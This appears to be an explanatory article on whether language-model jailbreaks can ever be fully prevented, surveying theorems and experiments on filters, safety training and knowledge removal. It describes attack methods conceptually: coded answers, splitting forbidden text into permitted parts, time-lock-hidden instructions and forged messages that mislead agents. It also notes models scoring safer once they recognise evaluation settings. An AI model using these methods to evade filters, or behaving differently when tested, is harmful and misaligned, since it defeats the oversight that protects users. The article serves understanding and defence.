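Testing every prompt is impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens. A computer testing a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁰ of them.

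*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys results that limit the hope of a mathematical proof covering all prompts at once. One result, by Agarwal, is that deciding whether a system has a given safety property on all possible inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. For systems that can run any program, the problem is undecidable, meaning no method can solve every case, however long it runs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly argues that no procedure for certifying highly capable AI can be infallible, complete and fast enough to use all at once.

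These results concern the hardest cases and, as Großmann acknowledges, do not show that every restricted system is hard to check. A developer could also accept a procedure that certifies some safe systems and leaves the rest undecided.

Undecidability also depends on programs that may run forever, whereas a chatbot's answer always ends. A 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*, cited in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), is titled "Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment". Limits on length remove the strict impossibility, because someone could then in principle test every prompt, but testing the 10²⁵⁰ prompts would still be impractical.

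A more limited kind of proof is already possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. This bound can be used to prove that the model is unsafe on that prompt, but not that the model is safe on it, and the result doesn't apply to any other prompt.

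Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts about evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with testing.

### A rare behaviour and the prompt that brings it out

The best-known argument that no amount of ordinary safety training could be enough comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

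*P* = *α* × *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) × *P*₊

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives a piece of text, *P*₋ is the probability under a badly behaved component, and *P*₊ is the probability under a well-behaved one. The weight *α* is the bad component's share before anyone types a prompt, and safety training makes it small.

The theorem assumes that *α* is above zero and that the bad component keeps behaving badly after any prompt. It also assumes that the two components produce measurably different text, so that each new sentence from the bad component provides, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, *β*, about which component produced it.

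Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad component's average is no higher than some negative number *γ*. For any small margin *ε*, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below *γ* + *ε*. The number of sentences it needs is:

*n* = (1/*β*) × (ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

If the bad component's share is one in a billion, *β* is 10 and *ε* is 0.1, this gives (20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4) ÷ 10 = 2.4, so three sentences are enough.

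So few sentences are needed because the model treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. With *β* at 10, each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies that component's odds by about 22,000. One sentence raises its share from one in a billion to about one in 45,000, two raise it to about a third, and three to above 99.9%.

| Bad component's starting share | Sentences needed if *β* is 10 | Sentences needed if *β* is 5 |
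|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2 | 4 |
| One in a billion | 3 | 5 |
| One in a trillion | 4 | 7 |
| One in 10³⁰ | 8 | 15 |

Safety training can therefore make a behaviour extremely rare without making the prompt that triggers it very long. Having the model write 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one would add only 0.7 of a sentence to that prompt when *β* is 10.

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities on Meta's Llama models, using traits such as agreeableness. Their estimates of *α* ranged from about one in 66 million to one in 11 trillion, and those of *β* from 5 to 20. They also trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and gave the copy's text to the original chatbot. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction, and a standard set of safety instructions delayed this by about one sentence.

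They found signs that safety training had raised *β* about fivefold. They conjecture that, if so, the training may have made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

The theorem's weakest point is its assumption that the model contains a harmful component. A model need not have a component that reliably produces the correct recipe for a toxin it has never learned about, even though it gives some tiny probability to almost any string of words, including that recipe. The theorem therefore fits attitudes and manners better than specialised knowledge. It also covers only the model. A separate input check might recognise the triggering text, because in the proof that text comes from the harmful component. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that limiting prompt length could, in theory, protect a model.

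Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that training which only changes the probabilities of a model's answers never removes the harmful ones. They also tested filters on a range of current models. As they gave the filters more computation, the measured rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero. But they identified harmful answers largely by keywords, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may have been harmless text containing suspicious words.

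### Can a filter always recognise harm?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters also have limits, starting with answers that contain computer programs. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and deletes the user's files if the calculation ever ends. To decide whether this program is harmful, a filter has to work out whether the calculation ends, and no method can do that for every calculation. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do, so no filter can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless.

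Glukhov and colleagues note that real computers have limited memory and real answers have limited length, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A filter could also let no harmful program through by blocking every program it cannot show to be safe. But it would then block some harmless programs too, which is the limitation named in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*.

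Their next argument does cover answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can write its answer in any code the user asks for, and that the user can decode it. The numbered-cities trick in the quiz app was one such code. If every possible code is available, any text can stand for any other, so a filter that reads only the answer must either allow every answer or block every answer.

An exchange classifier has more information, because it also reads the request in which the user set up the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover methods that combine several sources of information, and they did not consider methods that read a model's internal activations. Anthropic's newest filters do both. The proof is therefore a good reason not to rely on checking the answer alone, but it doesn't show that those filters must fail.

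### Permitted parts and a forbidden whole

Decomposition is harder to rule out, because each answer can be harmless even after the user has decoded it. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text *w* as a set of parts and a plan *S* for combining them:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

If the developer permits each part of *w*, a user can request the parts in separate conversations and assemble *w*, even if a filter judges each individual answer correctly.

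Even if the quiz app could say only "yes" or "no", a child could still get the answer out of it. Five replies are enough to identify one of 26 letters, since 2⁵ is 32, so 55 questions would reveal all 11 letters of "Ulaanbaatar". The app would reveal nothing only if it gave the same reply to every question.

This result is limited because a user may need to know a great deal to combine the parts. For example, anyone can get the letters of the alphabet from a chatbot, but arranging them into instructions for a weapon requires already knowing the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues say the risk has to be judged case by case. The risk is greatest when the plan is common knowledge and the parts are difficult to make, as with some software.

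The argument also depends on nobody examining the parts together. Monitors that link conversations weaken that assumption, which is why Glukhov and colleagues recommend user monitoring and access controls. But a company cannot examine parts or plans held elsewhere, as in the attack described earlier that split the work between an open model and copies of GPT-5.2.

### Requests that a weaker filter cannot read

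A filter normally uses much less computing power than the model it protects, because otherwise it would add too much to the cost of every answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can make some jailbreaks impossible for any such filter to catch.

Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation that adding processors can't speed up. Suppose a filter can spend one second on a request, the model can spend ten, and opening the sealed message takes five. The filter must decide before it can open the message, but the model has time to open it and follow the instructions inside.

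The filter can't block everything that looks sealed, because in the proof the message is hidden in a prompt that looks innocent to any filter with so little computing power. Informally, the theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

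Ball and colleagues show only that "there exist a language model" with this weakness. The model they construct finds the hidden message, opens it and obeys it, and they admit that this behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from a system on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

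Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a later experiment with a far simpler disguise, which the models behind Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could decode but their filters could not. This shows that the gap between what filters and models can decode matters in real products. But a developer could train a filter to recognise that particular disguise. The article's headline is also broader than the theorem, which doesn't cover every model.

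A filter as powerful as the model would avoid this problem. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to make sure the filter was trustworthy, and might as well use it in place of the model. This objection is less convincing for dangerous subjects, where a company might be willing to pay twice as much to check a small share of its traffic.

Putting the check inside the model takes less computation and avoids the theorem, which applies to filters that have no access to the model's internal workings while it is in use. A linear probe uses numbers the model has already computed, so it can benefit from the model's work in decoding a disguised request. Refusal training also acts inside the model. Neither method comes with a guarantee, but the proof doesn't rule them out, and Ball and colleagues conclude that a safe system's intelligence and judgement belong together.

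They also prove that no efficient filter, even one with more computing power than the model, can recognise certain harmful answers. The harm in these answers is hidden in their consequences, as in a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. This result is less relevant to most jailbreaks, because someone who wants instructions needs to be able to understand them.

### Two more theorems from 2026

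*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defence which rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot have all three of these properties: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts stay unchanged, and every result is safe.

Prompts can be placed on a line from 0 (clearly safe) to 1 (clearly unsafe), where only those below 0.5 count as safe. The defence must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If its output can't jump suddenly between nearly identical prompts, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt doesn't count as safe. If risk also rises steeply enough near 0.5, some prompts well inside the unsafe region get through too. The researchers checked the theory in Lean, a computer language for verifying proofs.

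The proof is correct but covers few of the defences that companies rely on. A filter that refuses a request makes the kind of jump that the theorem excludes. Bhatt and colleagues say that their results don't apply to safety training, output filters, human review or systems that reject prompts.

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, argues more broadly that some prompt will always be able to evade a system's guardrails. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, treats guardrails as a finite set of rules and extends a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

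This conclusion makes more sense as a claim about systems that remain useful, because the single rule "refuse everything" would defeat every prompt. Vassilev still recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates and plans for recovering quickly, so that finding a new jailbreak takes more resources than attackers have.

### The same question from different people

One practical argument is that attackers and legitimate users can ask the same question. Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the same question about a software flaw. Of these, 999 want to repair the flaw and one wants to exploit it. A filter that has only the question must treat them all alike, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks the 999 defenders too.

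*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. An attacker can supply a false fact that would make an action appropriate if it were true, such as a forged message that appears to come from the right person. If the agent has no way to check, the forgery and an honest message are the same text to it, so any fixed policy must treat them alike. The paper calls this part of its argument informal, but it is hard to refute.

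Vetting gives the developer more evidence, though a vetted user can still lie about a particular request. The developer could also answer the question for everyone. An attacker would then not need a jailbreak, but the misuse would remain. The dual-use argument is therefore an even stronger reason to doubt that misuse can be eliminated than to doubt that jailbreaks can.

### The lesson of image classifiers

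Research on defending image classifiers against altered images gives another reason for pessimism. In a standard version of the problem, an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3%. Even with this clear limit on the attack, Rando and colleagues describe the problem as largely unsolved after a decade of research.

Some defences for images come with a mathematical guarantee that holds within a fixed range of changes to the image. For jailbreaks, researchers have no comparable range for changes to language and no formal definition of harm. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress.

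Some researchers think jailbreaks may be a simpler problem, because an image classifier must be able to use every label in the right context, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context. This hope is reasonable for a narrow ban, such as one on instructions for making nerve agents, but less so for cybersecurity, where the right answer depends on who is asking. In either case, ten years without a solution shows that a problem is hard but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

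### Existence is not cost

Most of these theorems prove that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would take to find it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute compared two systems, one of which took ten minutes to break and the other more than seven hours. A theorem about perfect defences applies equally to both, but the difference in time matters a great deal to an attacker.

Even a short jailbreak prompt can be hard to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, three sentences of 20 tokens each allow 10³⁰⁰ combinations. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives the length of the prompt but not the time needed to search for it.

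However, they also prove, under an additional assumption, that most sufficiently long texts from the bad component will trigger the behaviour. An attacker who can train a similar model to behave badly might therefore produce such texts with little effort, as the researchers did with Llama 2. Attackers have no such easy source for many commercial systems, but the experiment shows that worst-case prompts can be common and easy to produce.

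### Could developers remove the knowledge instead?

A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that a model lacks. If a developer could completely remove dangerous knowledge from a model, attackers seeking that knowledge would gain little, even if they got past every filter.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out documents connected with biological threats. They first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. In one version, a classifier then examined some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training set.

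The filtered models did poorly on proxy questions about dangerous biology, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is more than ten times as much training as existing safeguards added after training could withstand. This is strong evidence that removing knowledge can work for small models and a well-defined subject.

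But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for instance through a search tool. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this problem would remain even if a developer removed the knowledge perfectly, so the developer would still need filters.

The size of the problem depends on how much the model adds to the information a user supplies. Suppose the quiz app's publisher removed every mention of Ulaanbaatar from the training data. A child could paste in an encyclopedia article about Mongolia and get the app to answer from it, but would gain nothing, because the answer was already in the article. Someone who supplied a technical paper and needed the model's help to apply it could gain much more. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

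Removing the right material is also difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the targeted documents, but only 44% of the documents it removed were targets. If a training set contained 1,000 dangerous documents, this filter would miss 20 of them and remove about 1,250 harmless ones. The paper proposes confining dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training so that the developer can remove them afterwards. Methods of this kind can tolerate some labelling mistakes.

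According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and keeping it out of the model's answers, and concludes that current techniques are not a general solution. Leaving material out of the training data isn't a complete guarantee either, because early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be missing from theirs.

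Removing knowledge from a model is most attractive where few people need that knowledge. In cybersecurity, a model that could not find software flaws would be of little use to attackers, but also to the people who fix those flaws.

### Could they refuse whole subjects?

A developer could leave the knowledge in the model and refuse every request on a dangerous subject, as Anthropic nearly did with biology when it launched Fable 5. It is easier to recognise that a question is about biology than to decide whether it is dangerous, so a broad ban should leave attackers fewer openings.

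A filter that tried to block all biology requests, rather than only those about weapons, would still miss some jailbreaks, because a disguise can hide a request's subject as well as its purpose. Ball and colleagues' theorem applies to both kinds of filter. An attacker could also present parts of a biological task as chemistry, statistics or programming.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a much stricter design in which the system accepts only approved inputs and gives only approved outputs. The quiz app could replace its chatbot with 200 buttons that each show one fixed hint. Users could not then trick it into writing "Ulaanbaatar", because they would have no way to enter text.

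The publisher would still have to check that no combination of hints revealed an answer. This would be easy if each hint concerned a different question, but 200 hints can be combined in about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ ways. For a large system, checking every combination could take an unreasonable amount of work. Jailbreaks can therefore be eliminated completely in a simple enough product, but only by giving up the open-ended conversation that makes a chatbot useful.

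### What developers say is attainable

Anthropic stated on June 30, 2026 that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". It expected people to find many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model by then, and the company hoped that it and its partners would find any major jailbreaks before criminals did.

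Anthropic had an interest in lowering expectations, because the US government had restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak and was only then lifting the restrictions. But the company says it made the same point when it launched the model, before the dispute began. It offers no proof that complete elimination is out of reach, and "probably" fairly describes the evidence for a general-purpose chatbot.

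In its account of Vassilev's work, NIST treats it as certain that a successful jailbreak prompt exists, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic makes. Rando and colleagues mention more hopeful researchers who disagree, some of whom would accept making a successful jailbreak unlikely enough.
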